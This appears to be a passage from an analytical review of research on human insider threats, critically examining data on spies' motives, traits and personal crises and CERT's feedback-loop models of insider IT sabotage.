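The biggest change is that money is less often the only motive. It was the only motive for 35 per cent of the 1980s cohort and 10 per cent of those who began later. Some of that drop may come from better records, because a coder with a thick file of court papers and emails will find more motives than one with two newspaper cuttings. The share of people with a single motive of any kind also fell, from 65 per cent in the earliest cohort to 33 per cent in the latest. But better records are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because money also became less common among people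 with a single motive, accounting for 26 of 34 in the 1980s and 7 of 22 afterwards.

### Money wanted and money received

Even if money is the leading motive, most spies received none. Herbig has payment figures for 172 of the 209 spies, and 94 of those received nothing. The unpaid share rose from 35 per cent in the earliest cohort to 60 per cent in the 1980s and 68 per cent since 1990 (34 of the 50 recent offenders whose payments are known).

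The motive figures are consistent with this, because the coders recorded what people wanted. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop, was in serious financial trouble when he offered information on radar for $25,000 to an FBI agent posing as a KGB agent. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 1985. Taylor and Snow count such people as spying for money even if nobody paid them. About half of Herbig's 94 unpaid offenders, 46 people, were also caught before they had passed anything on. Another 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not ask for payment. The remaining 24 went unpaid for other reasons.

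Even those who were paid mostly received modest sums. Four people made a million dollars or more: Larry Wu-Tai Chin, John Walker, Clyde Conrad and the CIA officer Aldrich Ames. All four had started before 1990. In the latest cohort, four people received between $1,000 and $10,000, nine received between $10,000 and $100,000, and three received more than that. Espionage has rarely made people rich, which suggests that those who spy for money misjudge how much they are likely to make, or are desperate enough to try anyway.

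Being paid also does not prove that somebody spied for the money. Chin had joined the Communist Party in China in 1942 and may have begun out of conviction, but Taylor and Snow believe that he kept spying increasingly to pay for an opulent life. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst, first approached Israeli military personnel out of sympathy for Israel, and his contacts later promised him $30,000 a year. Assigning either man a single motive would leave out why he started or why he continued.

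### Ranking motives from the outside

PERSEREC's coders used only published sources to rank motives as primary, secondary or tertiary. Herbig calls this "necessarily a subjective judgment". She prefers evidence from the time of the crime, because spies tend to view their past intentions generously after they are caught. For some spies, however, later explanations are the only evidence.

The case of Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, shows how much a judgement about motive can depend on the evidence. He passed classified papers to Tai Shen Kuo, a New Orleans businessman who worked for a Chinese official but claimed that the papers were going to Taiwan. Kuo paid for trips to Las Vegas and for Bergersen's gambling, and suggested that Bergersen might become a partner in a consulting firm. A hidden FBI camera filmed Kuo putting a bundle of cash into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen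 denied in court that he had done it for money and blamed addictions to alcohol and gambling. Herbig puts money first among his motives, followed by ingratiation with a generous friend and the hope of advancement. She thinks the hope of advancement may have mattered as much as the friendship.

Without the film, a coder might have ranked those motives differently. Most cases have no such film, and some motives leave better evidence than others. A payment may show up in a bank account, but years of resentment may leave no trace unless the person complained to somebody. Loyalty and helpfulness are also attractive motives to claim before a judge. Herbig notes how often offenders say they were only trying to help a lover, a parent or the people of Cuba.

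Motives in newer cases are also hard to classify. Nathan Laatsch offered secrets because he disagreed with the Trump administration's values, but later asked for foreign citizenship in return. One coder might record his motive as divided loyalties, another might record disgruntlement, and a third might count citizenship as payment.

Taylor and Snow's study offers a rough check, because they separately coded the motives of 139 Americans charged with spying, most of them during the Cold War. Money was the main motive in 55 per cent of cases and ideology in 24 per cent. For the 142 people in Herbig's data who began before 1990, the corresponding figures are 54 per cent for money and 20 per cent for divided loyalties. The figures for money are close, although the two lists are not identical and the studies used different definitions. Disgruntlement was the main motive in 3 per cent of Taylor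 and Snow's cases, but 12 per cent of Herbig's.

So money's lead during the Cold War does not depend on one team's judgement, but the size of the smaller categories does. The ranking since 1990 is fragile too. Money was the main motive of 25 people and divided loyalties of 24, so reclassifying one person could produce a tie.

### From MICE to RASCLS

Burkett objects to MICE mainly because it makes recruiters worse at their work. An officer who thinks an agent is spying for money will try to control him with money. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, an operations officer of the early Cold War, who had often seen American officers cut off an agent's funds to enforce discipline. Felix found that this could turn a committed agent into a mere pensioner whose information was unreliable. Burkett also thinks that a scheme built on weaknesses encourages officers to see their agents as flawed people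 who need controlling.

His alternative takes six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini and applies them to recruitment under the name RASCLS:

- Reciprocation: people feel obliged to return favours, so the officer starts with a small one, such as help with a visa.
- Authority: people comply more readily with someone who seems powerful, so the officer hints at influence beyond his official job.
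- Scarcity: a chance seems more valuable if it may soon disappear, so the officer presses for a quick decision.
- Commitment and consistency: people like to act in keeping with what they have already done, so a harmless internal telephone directory can lead to secret papers.
- Liking: people warm to those who resemble them, so the officer looks for shared interests and offers praise.
- Social proof: people look to others to see what is normal, so the officer mentions agents who have done the same thing safely.

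In one series of experiments testing these ideas, Cialdini found that people who first heard a demanding request were more likely to agree to a smaller one than people who heard only the smaller one. He had noticed the effect when a Boy Scout offered him a five-dollar circus ticket, then chocolate bars at a dollar each. Cialdini bought two bars, although he did not like chocolate.

Burkett uses Ames to show what the principles add. Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 planning to sell a limited amount of information, once, for $50,000, to avoid bankruptcy. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's head of counterintelligence there, paid him and told him that the KGB's only concern was his safety. Cherkashin then asked how it could protect him without knowing who could inform on him. Ames wrote out the names of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union. In Burkett's view, money explains why Ames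 went to the embassy, but he wrote the list because Cherkashin flattered him and made him feel that they were partners.

That reading is plausible, but a simpler one also fits the facts. Ames knew that some of those sources could expose him, so he had a selfish reason to name them once he had committed himself. Also, the account of the meeting comes from Cherkashin's memoir, and a recruiter has reason to stress his own skill.

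RASCLS is more convincing as an account of how a relationship deepens. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running*, Jerry O'Shea, a former senior intelligence officer, recalls a deeply religious agent he had in a country that did not allow religion. The two men prayed together, which became an important part of their bond. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who passed secrets to Moscow on and off for 15 years, complained to his handlers of "a long and lonely time" when they failed to reply in 2000. Neither money nor ideology accounts for that attachment.

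But the six principles do not explain who becomes a spy. Burkett describes them as universal human responses, so they apply equally to the many people no recruiter could turn. They also explain little about a volunteer's first step, because a volunteer has not yet met a case officer to like or feel indebted to. The experiments behind the principles involved everyday requests, and Burkett supports applying them to espionage by reinterpreting old cases, not by comparing successful recruitments with failed ones.

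### What money meant to the spy

In a 2014 article summarized by Herbig, Terry Thompson, a research psychologist at the CIA, concluded from interviews with convicted spies that the personal and cultural meanings of money can matter as much as need, greed or debt. Lacking money may mean lacking success, status or power. Thompson cites Ames, who later said the $50,000 mattered because of what it showed about him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure."

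Thompson thinks some spies are driven by a pressing need for money rather than wounded pride. In his view, they cannot put off meeting that need or plan a lawful way out, and espionage solves the problem almost at once. Charney and Irvin also describe a suggestion from his 2009 book that a taste for risk may both attract people to intelligence work and lead them into bad financial decisions, so the person who seems suited to the job may also be the one who runs into debt. This is more useful than just listing money as a motive, because it connects the motive to habits that an employer could study.

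Charney, a psychiatrist who interviewed Hanssen and two other convicted spies at length, also considers MICE inadequate. He believes that an intolerable sense of personal failure, as the spy privately defines it, underlies the usual motives. Three men are a small sample for that claim, and Charney met them as a member of their defence teams. The claim is also hard to test, because one could say that even a spy with a good career and a happy family had failed by some standard of his own.

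Ames's remark is open to doubt for a different reason. He made it after his arrest, and wounded pride makes a more sympathetic story than greed. He also said that he had been under great financial pressure and had thought of a scam to get money out of the KGB. Both accounts may be true, but his remark about failure is the kind of after-the-fact explanation that Herbig advises coders to treat with caution.

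### A motive that millions share

Herbig lists five things that espionage requires: opportunity, the idea of doing it, a motive, a lack of inner restraint, and ineffective outside restraint. A motive label describes only one of these. When asked why he had turned to spying, Cavanagh said, "I didn't have the foggiest idea of how to rob a bank." His need for money explains why he wanted $25,000, but he tried to get it through espionage because he had access to secret papers.

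The label also does little to explain why Cavanagh did it and his colleagues did not. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever betray it. Suppose that half of all spies act mainly for money, which is close to Herbig's figure, and that one cleared employee in ten wants money just as badly. The motive would then be five times as common among spies as among employees in general, which would raise the risk for someone with the motive from one in 100,000 to five in 100,000. The other 99,995 would stay honest. The one-in-ten figure is invented, since no one has measured how many loyal employees share the motive. If it were one in two, knowing the motive would not change the estimate.

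Motives are more useful to investigators, because they affect the traces a spy leaves. Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning about $62,000 a year, but a search for unexplained wealth would not have found Montes, who took no salary from Cuba. An investigator who expects one motive may overlook people with another. Taylor and Snow report that a reviewer suggested the CIA had trouble finding people like Ames because it was looking for people like Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow out of conviction. Looking mainly for sudden wealth could now cause the opposite mistake, since only 12 of the 50 recent offenders whose payments are known received $10,000 or more.

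## Personal traits, crises and triggers

A motive alone cannot explain why one employee turns to spying and a colleague doesn't, so researchers have also studied what spies were like before they began and what was happening in their lives at the time. A trait, like a motive, is informative only if it is more common among spies than among loyal colleagues with the same access. In the notation used earlier, a trait multiplies the estimated risk by P(T | B) / P(T).

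### Sex, age and education

The percentages in this table leave out people for whom Herbig had no information.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 96% | 88% | 91% |
| Under 30 when they began | 38% | 55% | 16% |
| 40 or over when they began | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| Married when they began | 71% | 51% | 57% |
| At least 16 years of education | 39% | 37% | 60% |
| In uniform | 50% | 47% | 24% |
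| No clearance when they began | 19% | 30% | 44% |

Herbig compares spies with the cleared workforce on only one of these traits, sex. She reports that men outnumber women four to one in government and military jobs with access to secrets. At that ratio, about 13 of the 67 people in the latest cohort would have been women, but only six were. Men's greater access to secrets therefore explains much of the male majority, but perhaps not all of it. Herbig adds that men commit more crimes of every kind and take more risks.

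The difference is of little use to a security officer. If men make up 80 per cent of people with access and 91 per cent of recent spies, knowing that an employee is a man multiplies the estimated risk by 0.91 / 0.80, or about 1.14. Taylor and Snow estimated the risk at below one in 100,000, so raising it by a seventh makes no practical difference. The four-to-one ratio of men to women with access also comes from a single 2012 source, and many people in the cohort never held a cleared job.

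The number of women in the data depends partly on whom men chose as accomplices. Herbig and Wiskoff found that ten of the eleven women in their 2002 data had worked with men, and that friends, lovers or husbands had recruited seven of them. Marta Velazquez, whose case became public in 2013, does not fit that pattern. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1983, when she was a graduate student, and she then recruited her friend Ana Montes.

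Age changed much more. Half of the latest cohort were 40 or over when they began spying, compared with a quarter of each earlier cohort. Benjamin Bishop was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference in Hawaii in 2011. He was a retired Army lieutenant colonel working as a contractor at US Pacific Command, with a Top Secret clearance. They became lovers, and he emailed her classified information in answer to questions about her research. On the forms for declaring foreign contacts, he gave a masculine version of her name. A court sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

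The rise in age does not show that older employees have become more likely to spy. The share of spies who were in the military halved between the 1980s and the latest cohort, and many of the earlier military spies were very young. Herbig gives no age distribution for people with clearances, so nobody can tell from her data whether a 50-year-old analyst is a greater risk than a 25-year-old one.

Education raises a similar problem. Of the 40 recent spies whose schooling Herbig could establish, 24 (60 per cent) had at least 16 years of it, which usually means a university degree. Herbig compares them with the general population in 2010, when 28 per cent of native-born adults had a bachelor's degree. But many engineering and intelligence jobs that need a security clearance also require a degree, so loyal employees in those jobs would also be better educated than the general population.

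Herbig also finds that spies have become more ethnically diverse, as the country has. White people made up 85 per cent of the first cohort and 55 per cent of the latest. She does not compare these shares with the cleared workforce either.

### Contractors and people without access

The number of government contractors among the spies rose from eight in each of the first two cohorts to 14 in the latest. Herbig attributes this to the hiring of more contractors after the September 2001 attacks, which also increased their share of security clearances. If their share of clearances grew as much as their share of the spies, the risk from each contractor did not change.

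The share of spies who had no clearance when they began rose more steeply, to 29 of the 66 recent cases in which Herbig knows the clearance. Her list of these 29 people suggests that clearances still matter despite this rise. Sixteen passed only unclassified information, though some of it was restricted. Five relied on an accomplice's access or memory, and six used papers they had kept or information they remembered from when they had access themselves. One stole classified material, and one only claimed to have access.

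Much of the increase therefore comes from cases that involved no classified secrets. The recent cohort includes a truck driver, a pizza parlour clerk, a taekwondo instructor and an airline gate agent. Their cases, like Andrew Daulton Lee's, are weak evidence about trusted employees. The most relevant people in the cohort are the 37 who held a clearance when their offences began and the six who had once had access. Herbig does not report traits separately for this group.

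### Project Slammer

Personality is harder to find in public records than age or employment. Project Slammer, the government's series of interviews with imprisoned spies, was an attempt to study it directly. The research proposal, *Understanding Espionage*, took its method from FBI specialists who had interviewed serial murderers. The planners expected some prisoners to refuse or lie, so they also wanted to question people close to them. They planned to compare each prisoner's psychological test results with any from when the prisoner was hired.

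MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, later worked on the project's data. Its *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research* dates the project to 1985–1998, although other accounts put the start in 1983. It reports that psychologists, psychiatrists, investigators and other specialists from eight federal agencies interviewed 45 convicted spies for an average of 14 hours each. They also interviewed 38 relatives, colleagues and other associates of 26 of the spies. For the other 19, there was no account from anyone close to the spy to compare with his own.

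An early summary, the Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990), covers only men, most of them volunteers. When they began spying, they thought they were special and deserved better than they had. They did not consider themselves bad people, and they saw espionage as a victimless crime. They felt their options were narrowing until espionage seemed reasonable. Almost all first thought of spying after reaching a position of trust.

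The interim report describes these observations as work in progress and does not give the number of men who held each belief. Many honest employees also think they deserve better. Feeling that they had no other option is more distinctive, but prisoners have an obvious reason to claim it. The timing is less open to doubt because it matches the British finding that most insiders joined with honest intentions.

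MITRE received funding in 2013 to turn the interviews into data that researchers could analyse. It cleaned the data, condensed 2,006 variables into 679, and compared the spies with US national averages. When MITRE described the work, it still needed money to collect the same information about employees presumed to be loyal. Without that information, the comparison has the same weakness as Herbig's education figures.

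In 2019, the clinical psychologist Mark Lenzenweger and his colleagues reported that the spies' Slammer test results showed raised levels of personality pathology, meaning lasting habits of thought and behaviour that cause trouble for a person or for others. This is better evidence than a journalist's description of a spy as vain or odd, because everyone who takes a standard test answers the same questions. However, the spies took the tests after they had been convicted, and prison may affect how people answer. Comparing these results with tests from the time of hiring could show which traits came first, but the planners expected to find such tests for only some of the spies.

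### Were the spies unusual people?

Psychologists disagree about how abnormal spies are. Shaw and Sellers (2015) write in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." They mention narcissistic, psychopathic and avoidant traits in espionage cases, and describe Jonathan Pollard as a man who had been bullied as a child and lied compulsively to impress people. But they accept that only a small minority of people with such traits ever harm their employer.

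*Understanding Espionage* reports that the psychologists who screened applicants for the CIA held a different view. They had noticed that a number of spies were psychologically unremarkable compared with their peers, and thought that circumstances had influenced these spies. The psychologists knew what ordinary applicants were like, unlike someone who studies only offenders.

Both views may be partly right. Screening turns away some applicants with obvious problems, so the people hired will differ less from one another, and a later spy may look much like the rest. But Shaw and Sellers's sentence is too strong unless the betrayal itself counts as proof that somebody was badly adjusted, and then it is true by definition and cannot help an employer before a betrayal happens.

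A criminal past is easier to check than a personality. John Walker joined the Navy after a judge offered him a choice between military service and jail for burglary. Roderick Ramsay, who sold NATO war plans as a member of Clyde Conrad's spy ring, had robbed a bank in Vermont the year he enlisted in the Army. But Herbig and Wiskoff found crimes against people or property in the histories of only 11 of their 150 spies. Screening probably lowers that number by keeping out many applicants with a record.

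### Alcohol

Drinking has the highest reported rate of any personal problem. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol. Eleven were heavy drinkers, nine said they drank more while spying, seven had been convicted of drink-driving, and 16 had a family history of alcoholism.

Shaw and Sellers call this a 2010 study, but 2010 is the date of the handbook cited in their endnote, which is for officials who decide on clearances. The study may be older. A later edition of the handbook, PERSEREC's *Adjudicative Desk Reference* (2014), has chapters on debt, gambling and foreign influence as well as alcohol.

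The nine spies who drank more during their espionage are weak evidence that alcohol led to it, because fear of arrest could have made them drink more. These nine and the 11 heavy drinkers add up to exactly 20, the number of spies with alcohol problems, so the two groups may not overlap. If they don't, the only alcohol problem reported for nearly half of the 20, apart from any convictions or family history, is drinking that increased after they began spying.

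Herbig and Wiskoff found alcohol problems in 40 of their 150 spies (27 per cent), compared with 83 per cent in the smaller study of 24. The 27 per cent is a minimum, and the smaller group may have been unrepresentative, so the true share probably lies between the two.

Another 40 of the 150 used illegal drugs, including 15 who also had alcohol problems. Herbig and Wiskoff write that roughly a quarter of the spies had one problem or both, but their own numbers give 65 people, or 43 per cent. Drugs were directly involved in some cases. Ramsay needed cash for his drug habit, and he used mostly marijuana and hashish to pay two men he recruited. Many of the spies were young soldiers of the 1970s and 1980s, so the 43 per cent should be compared with the rate among their loyal comrades, for which Herbig and Wiskoff had no figures.

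### A crisis and then a trigger

Traits such as these usually last for years, so they cannot explain why someone begins to spy at a particular time. Terry Thompson, the CIA psychologist whose work on the meaning of money Herbig describes, divides the path to espionage into two stages. First, a personal problem grows into a crisis over some months, while the person considers espionage as a way out but resists it. Then a trigger, usually an unwelcome event, makes the person act.

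The trigger may be trivial. Herbig gives the example of someone going through an expensive divorce who copes until one more lawyer's bill arrives. The bill is no worse than the earlier ones, but it sets off the plan. On this account, explaining both the decision and its timing requires looking at the divorce as well as the bill.

Thomas Cavanagh, the Northrop engineer who offered radar secrets for $25,000, fits the account well. Herbig and Wiskoff describe how his marriage failed in 1984 and left him with debts he could not pay. His five-yearly security review was approaching, and he was afraid that investigators would discover the debts and withdraw his clearance, which would cost him his job. The debts and the failed marriage were the crisis, and the review can be seen as the trigger.

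Jeffrey Carney's case has a clear crisis but no obvious trigger. In 1983 he was an Air Force sergeant in Berlin with access to highly classified material. He was struggling with the realisation that he was gay, and he knew his unit was hostile to gay people. He told friends that he might hurt himself and asked his supervisors to take away his clearance. They sent him for psychiatric counselling but let him keep his access because he would have been hard to replace. Carney began crossing the Berlin Wall to spend time with East German agents, who treated him kindly, and he gave them secrets for six years.

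Both stories make sense, but Herbig and Wiskoff chose them as illustrations. How common the pattern is depends on the whole set of cases.

### Crises in the PERSEREC cases

In an appendix to her 2017 report, Herbig counts the crises and triggers that the coders found. A crisis counted only if it occurred in the six months before the espionage began. One person can appear in several rows, and all percentages are shares of the 209 people.

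| Recorded before espionage began | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem or crisis** | | |
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Wanted money or was greedy | 36 | 17% |
| Financial irresponsibility | 22 | 11% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Began an extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Moved home | 13 | 6% |
| New engagement or marriage | 11 | 5% |
| New partner | 10 | 5% |
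| Physical separation from partner | 8 | 4% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |
| Diagnosis of a terminal illness | 5 | 2% |
| **Trigger** | | |
| Immediate financial crisis | 16 | 8% |
| Conflict with others or at work | 16 | 8% |
| Separation or divorce | 5 | 2% |
| Threat to self or family | 2 | 1% |

The coders recorded 39 triggers in total, so they found one for at most 19 per cent of the spies and none for at least 170. These data offer little support for the second stage of Thompson's account as a general rule. They do not refute it, though, since newspapers would seldom report a trigger such as a lawyer's bill or an insult from a manager.

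Debt is by far the most common problem, but it is only loosely a crisis, because someone who had owed money for ten years before spying would still count as having had debts in the last six months. Greed is a trait, or perhaps a motive, rather than a crisis. In 2002 the corresponding category was "debts that generated willingness to sell data", so a coder had to decide that the debts had contributed to the crime before recording them. By definition, this category excluded loyal employees with the same debts.

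Family and relationship problems are harder to count. The nine rows from marital problems to terminal illness contain 113 entries, but one failing marriage could account for four of them: marital problems, an affair, a separation and a new partner. The entries could represent as few as 20 people or as many as 113. In 2002, Herbig and Wiskoff counted people instead, and found that 41 of 150, or 27 per cent, had gone through at least one event from a very similar list in the months before they tried to spy.

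That figure is also a minimum, and Herbig and Wiskoff think it likely that many of the other 109 had such experiences. They add that most people have unexpected ups and downs in any eight-month period, which makes the finding less striking. No one has measured what share of loyal employees would show such an event in equally patchy sources. To illustrate with two invented shares, a quarter would make the factor 0.27 / 0.25, barely more than one, and a tenth would make it 2.7.

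The coders also recorded whether people had noticed a radical change in the spy's behaviour. They found reports of a change before the espionage for 16 of the 209 spies, nine of whom still behaved differently while they spied. Most crises may have been mild or well hidden, or colleagues may have been reluctant to report what they noticed, a reluctance PERSEREC has found in separate research.

### Where 78 and 92 per cent come from

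Shaw and Sellers give much higher figures for trouble at work. They write that 78 per cent of insiders had at least one negative work-related event before communicating with a foreign government, and 92 per cent had one before giving it information. Their examples are a poor performance review, a stressful working environment and problems with other people.

The endnote cites a 2010 manuscript by Rhiannon Weaver of the Software Engineering Institute. She called it a preliminary chronological analysis of a database shared by the Defense Intelligence Agency and CERT. Shaw and Sellers list it as unpublished and do not say how many cases it covered, how the coders defined a negative event or how far back the coders looked. Readers therefore cannot check the percentages as they can check PERSEREC's.

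The gap exists partly because the two sources count different things. Most of Herbig's rows concern money, family and love. She has no row for a bad review or a missed promotion, and she records conflict at work only if it seemed to set off the espionage. A spy with a happy marriage and a hostile manager could be missing from her table but counted in Weaver's 78 per cent. A stressful working environment is also a broad category, and many honest employees would say they work in one.

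The periods may differ as well. Herbig's crises fall within six months, whereas Shaw and Sellers mention no limit. Over a whole career, almost everybody has some trouble at work. Suppose that an ordinary employee has a 30 per cent chance of at least one negative event in any year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one in n years is then

1 − 0.7ⁿ,

which is 76 per cent after four years and 92 per cent after seven. The 30 per cent is invented, but the example shows that figures like Weaver's could arise even if spies had no more trouble than their colleagues.

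The same reasoning applies to the rise from 78 to 92 per cent. If both figures describe the same people, the second must be at least as high as the first, because it covers a longer period. Events between the first contact and the first delivery also cannot have caused the decision to make contact, so only the 78 per cent figure is relevant to how espionage begins. Some of these events may have resulted from that decision, if a person who was planning to spy neglected the job or quarrelled with colleagues.

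Missing data probably also explain part of the gap. Weaver may have had access to personnel files or investigators' reports, which would mention bad reviews that newspapers would not report. If so, her figures are closer to the true share of spies with trouble at work, and PERSEREC's are too low even for the problems it counts.

Hindsight affects both sources. After an arrest, investigators and reporters search a spy's past for an explanation, but they don't search the pasts of loyal colleagues. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, spied for Cuba for 30 years with his wife Gwendolyn. Herbig writes that they met in middle age, after both had had failed marriages and he had killed a teenage girl in a car accident. They were also disillusioned with American politics and saw spying as an adventure to share. Someone could attribute their spying to any of several crises in that history, but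 could attribute it to ideology or romance just as easily.

Spies' own accounts can be vague about timing. Thomas Dolce, a civilian Army employee, told an interviewer that his mother had died suddenly and that his wife was diagnosed with cancer about a year later. His wife died about three years after the diagnosis. Shaw and Sellers present this family tragedy as the stressor in his case. But Dolce said only that most of his espionage took place in those years, which does not establish that he began because of his losses.

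### How often a crisis came first

A personal crisis came before espionage in some cases, and Cavanagh's and Carney's are convincing examples. PERSEREC's records show that about a quarter of spies had a family or relationship upheaval beforehand and a third had debts, though the true shares are probably higher. The records do not support the claim that a crisis came first in most cases, unless "crisis" includes long-standing debt or any trouble at work, which a great many loyal employees also experience.

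The two-stage account also fits volunteers better than recruits. It describes a person who thinks about espionage for months and then acts, as a volunteer does. With a recruit, the foreign service or friend who makes the approach largely decides the timing. Velazquez and Montes were graduate students when they agreed to work for Cuba, before either had a long career that could have gone wrong. If Thompson is right, crises should be more common among volunteers. Herbig's database should allow that comparison, but she does not report crises separately for the two groups.

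To find out whether a crisis raises the risk, researchers would need to examine the same six months in the lives of loyal employees with similar jobs, using the same sources and definitions. MITRE's unfinished comparison group could have provided this comparison. Meanwhile, employers have some reason to help people through debt or divorce, and Herbig and Wiskoff describe assistance programmes that aim to make espionage less likely by doing so. Employers can offer this help without knowing which employee might otherwise have become a spy.

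## The CERT models of sabotage, theft and fraud

PERSEREC's records of spies contain little about trouble at work, but CERT's research on sabotage treats it as the main cause. This research began with the Insider Threat Study, a joint project with the US Secret Service. CERT used the study's cases to model how an ordinary grievance can grow into an attack, and later built separate models for other crimes.

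### Forty-nine acts of sabotage

Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined the project's 49 sabotage cases. They answered several hundred questions about each case, working backwards from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. They interviewed people from 25 companies and 39 police or prosecution agencies, but only one of the saboteurs, so their account of the saboteurs' feelings comes mostly from victims, investigators and case files.

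Eighty-six per cent of the saboteurs held technical jobs, and system administrators were the largest group at 38 per cent. The saboteurs were aged 17 to 60, with an average age of 32, and 96 per cent were men. About half were married, and 30 per cent had been in trouble with the police. Keeney and colleagues conclude that there is no demographic profile of a malicious insider. Sex and occupation look like exceptions, though system administrators may simply have had the best opportunity to commit sabotage.

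The percentages below leave out cases with no information on the point.

| Before the attack | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| An event or series of events triggered it | 92% |
| The insider held a grievance | 85% |
| Revenge was at least part of the motive | 84% |
| Someone had noticed concerning behaviour | 80% |
| The insider made plans to do harm | 62% |
| Others saw the insider as disgruntled | 57% |
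| Others knew something of the plans or activities | 31% |
| The insider made a direct threat | 20% |

The triggers included termination of employment (47 per cent), a dispute with a current or former employer (20 per cent) and a demotion or transfer (13 per cent). One company suspended a graphic artist for absenteeism, and later that day he broke into its network and defaced the website he had built for it. He told the police he had been angry about the suspension.

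PERSEREC's coders found a trigger for at most 19 per cent of spies. Part of the difference between spies and saboteurs is probably real, since sabotage is often revenge for something in particular. But the sabotage researchers also had better files and were looking for the origin of each attack.

The concerning behaviour was mostly ordinary: lateness, absence, arguments with colleagues and poor work. Threats are more distinctive, but only one saboteur threatened his target directly. The others told someone else, so a manager would have learned of the threat only if that person passed it on.

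### How many had lost their jobs

Shaw and Sellers write that dismissed employees committed over 80 per cent of such sabotage. In the 2005 study, only about a third of the 49 saboteurs had been fired or laid off. Former employees and contractors made up 29 of the 49 (59 per cent). Employers had fired about 14 of those 29 (48 per cent) and laid off about two (7 per cent), while 38 per cent had resigned.

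The word "termination" may have caused some of the confusion. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, write that most insiders attacked after termination, but the 59 per cent figure they cite includes people who resigned. A higher figure could also come from a smaller set of PERSEREC sabotage cases, in which Band and colleagues report that every employee attacked after termination or suspension. Shaw's study of that material drew on ten cases, too few for a general percentage.

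Even 59 per cent may overstate the share of former employees. In a 2006 survey that Band and colleagues cite, 72 per cent of organisations that had suffered insider attacks had handled at least one without involving the police or taking legal action. An employer can quietly get rid of a saboteur who still works there, but it has less power over one who has left, and so has more reason to call the police. If employers often act this way, any collection built from police and court files will over-represent former employees.

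### Feedback loops

CERT used system dynamics to show how a case develops. This method models how the parts of a problem affect one another over time. The modeller lists the things that change, such as disgruntlement or the amount of monitoring, and draws an arrow wherever one affects another. An arrow is positive if the two things move in the same direction and negative if they move in opposite directions.

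A chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point is a feedback loop. A loop with an odd number of negative arrows is a balancing loop, which resists change, as a thermostat does. If the number is even, or there are none, it is a reinforcing loop, which amplifies change, as in a flu epidemic.

Sanctions are part of both a balancing loop and a reinforcing loop. In the balancing loop, more rule-breaking leads to more sanctions, which increase the employee's fear of being caught, and that fear reduces rule-breaking. Only the last arrow, from fear to rule-breaking, is negative. In the reinforcing loop, rule-breaking leads to sanctions, which increase disgruntlement, and disgruntlement leads to more rule-breaking. All of these arrows are positive.

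A manager cannot tell from the diagram alone which loop will have the stronger effect. Suppose a sanction increases rule-breaking by an amount a through resentment and reduces it by an amount b through fear, so that the net effect is a − b. The arrows' signs show that a and b are both positive, but not which is larger. Researchers would have to measure them to find out.

### From disappointment to attack

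The sabotage model starts with an employee's expectations. A system administrator in a young company may be free to run the network as he likes. If managers are lax, he takes more liberties and comes to expect them. Then he loses them, perhaps because of a strict new supervisor or a missed promotion. He resents the loss and begins to quarrel, miss work or ignore rules. His managers respond with sanctions, which may restrict him further and make him angrier.

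In *Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat (MERIT)*, Cappelli, Desai and colleagues simulated this process for an invented company, iAssemble, and its administrator, Ian Archer. The company's rules give each employee 10 units of freedom to use the computer system. Under a lax supervisor, Archer's actual and expected freedom rise together, and by week 20 he expects about 40 per cent more freedom than the rules allow. A strict new supervisor then cuts his actual freedom back to 10, but his expected freedom does not fall close to 10 until about week 92.

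The weeks after the change are the most dangerous. By about week 24, Archer's disgruntlement is almost three times its normal level, and his supervisor's sanctions have reduced his freedom again. He receives two sanctions if the company does little to help him, but only one if it offers help early. Nobody has measured a real administrator's "units of freedom", so these numbers illustrate the modellers' assumptions, one of which is that help reduces disgruntlement.

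A real case in Band and colleagues follows much the same course. A system administrator had built a manufacturer's original network, but as the firm expanded, it chose people with more technical expertise to lead the work. After he had conflicts with colleagues, including a physical confrontation, the firm demoted him and put him under someone he had once supervised. He moved the programs that ran the factory onto a single server and wrote a logic bomb, malicious code that runs at a set time or after a set event. He tested it three times after hours. Shortly before the firm dismissed him, he intimidated an employee into letting him take home the only backup tapes.

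The logic bomb deleted the programs, and the firm never recovered them. It lost more than $10 million and laid off 80 people. The administrator's supervisor had tried to dismiss him earlier, but the owners, who had known him for years, refused.

CERT calls the owners' mistake a trust trap. Managers who trust an employee monitor him less, so they find fewer signs of trouble, which seems to confirm that he deserves their trust. Meanwhile, he can create ways into the system that nobody else knows about, such as a backdoor account. The more of these he has, the more easily he can hide what he is doing.

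The final requirement is access. In the 2005 study, 43 per cent of the saboteurs still had authorised access when they attacked. Another 26 per cent had left but their employers had not disabled their access, and the remaining 31 per cent got in even though their employers had. One developer, laid off just before Christmas, used a former colleague's username and password. Of the 26 organisations for which Keeney and colleagues had the information, 65 per cent did not change shared passwords when an employee left.

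### How well the cases fit the model

Moore and colleagues based the sabotage model on 30 cases. They report that all 30 saboteurs had personal predispositions and unmet expectations, and that 97 per cent had experienced a stressful event. Despite these high figures, there are several reasons to doubt that the model describes nearly every saboteur.

The researchers chose these 30 cases because the files contained enough information about the events in the model. A saboteur who gave no warning would probably have a thinner file and be left out. The share of saboteurs whose behaviour had worried others was 80 per cent in the 49 cases and 97 per cent in the 30, although Band and colleagues reported 90 per cent for their set of 30. They also had information on predispositions for only 60 per cent of their sabotage cases, or 18 people, so "all" may mean all of those 18.

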